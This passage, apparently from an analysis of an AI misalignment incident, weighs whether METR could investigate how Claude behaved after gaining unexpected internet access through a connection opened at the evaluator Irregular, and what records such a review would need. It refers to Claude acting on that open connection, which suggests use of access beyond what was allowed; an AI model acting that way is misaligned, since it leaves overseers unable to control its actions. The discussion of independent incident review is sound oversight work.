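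METR seems well placed to examine how the models behaved. In July it published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which covers the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. METR can also check whether Anthropic's account of its own mistakes is fair, for example by asking employees whether anyone had noticed signs of internet access before July.

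Irregular's part in the failure is harder to investigate. The access Anthropic has described covers its own transcripts and employees. Anthropic has not mentioned access to Irregular's staff, network settings or internal messages, or to the runs Irregular carried out for other customers. METR may learn some of this from Anthropic's correspondence with Irregular, and Irregular could choose to cooperate. Otherwise, METR could establish what Claude did with the open connection, but might not be able to say who at Irregular opened it, when, or why nobody there noticed.

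An investigation of the whole failure would need Irregular's records and the consent of all four developers, or an authority that could compel them all to cooperate. METR would be an awkward choice to lead it because it has worked with the same four developers, depends on them for access, and might one day have to explain a failure of its own. Irregular did not announce an outside review in its August account.
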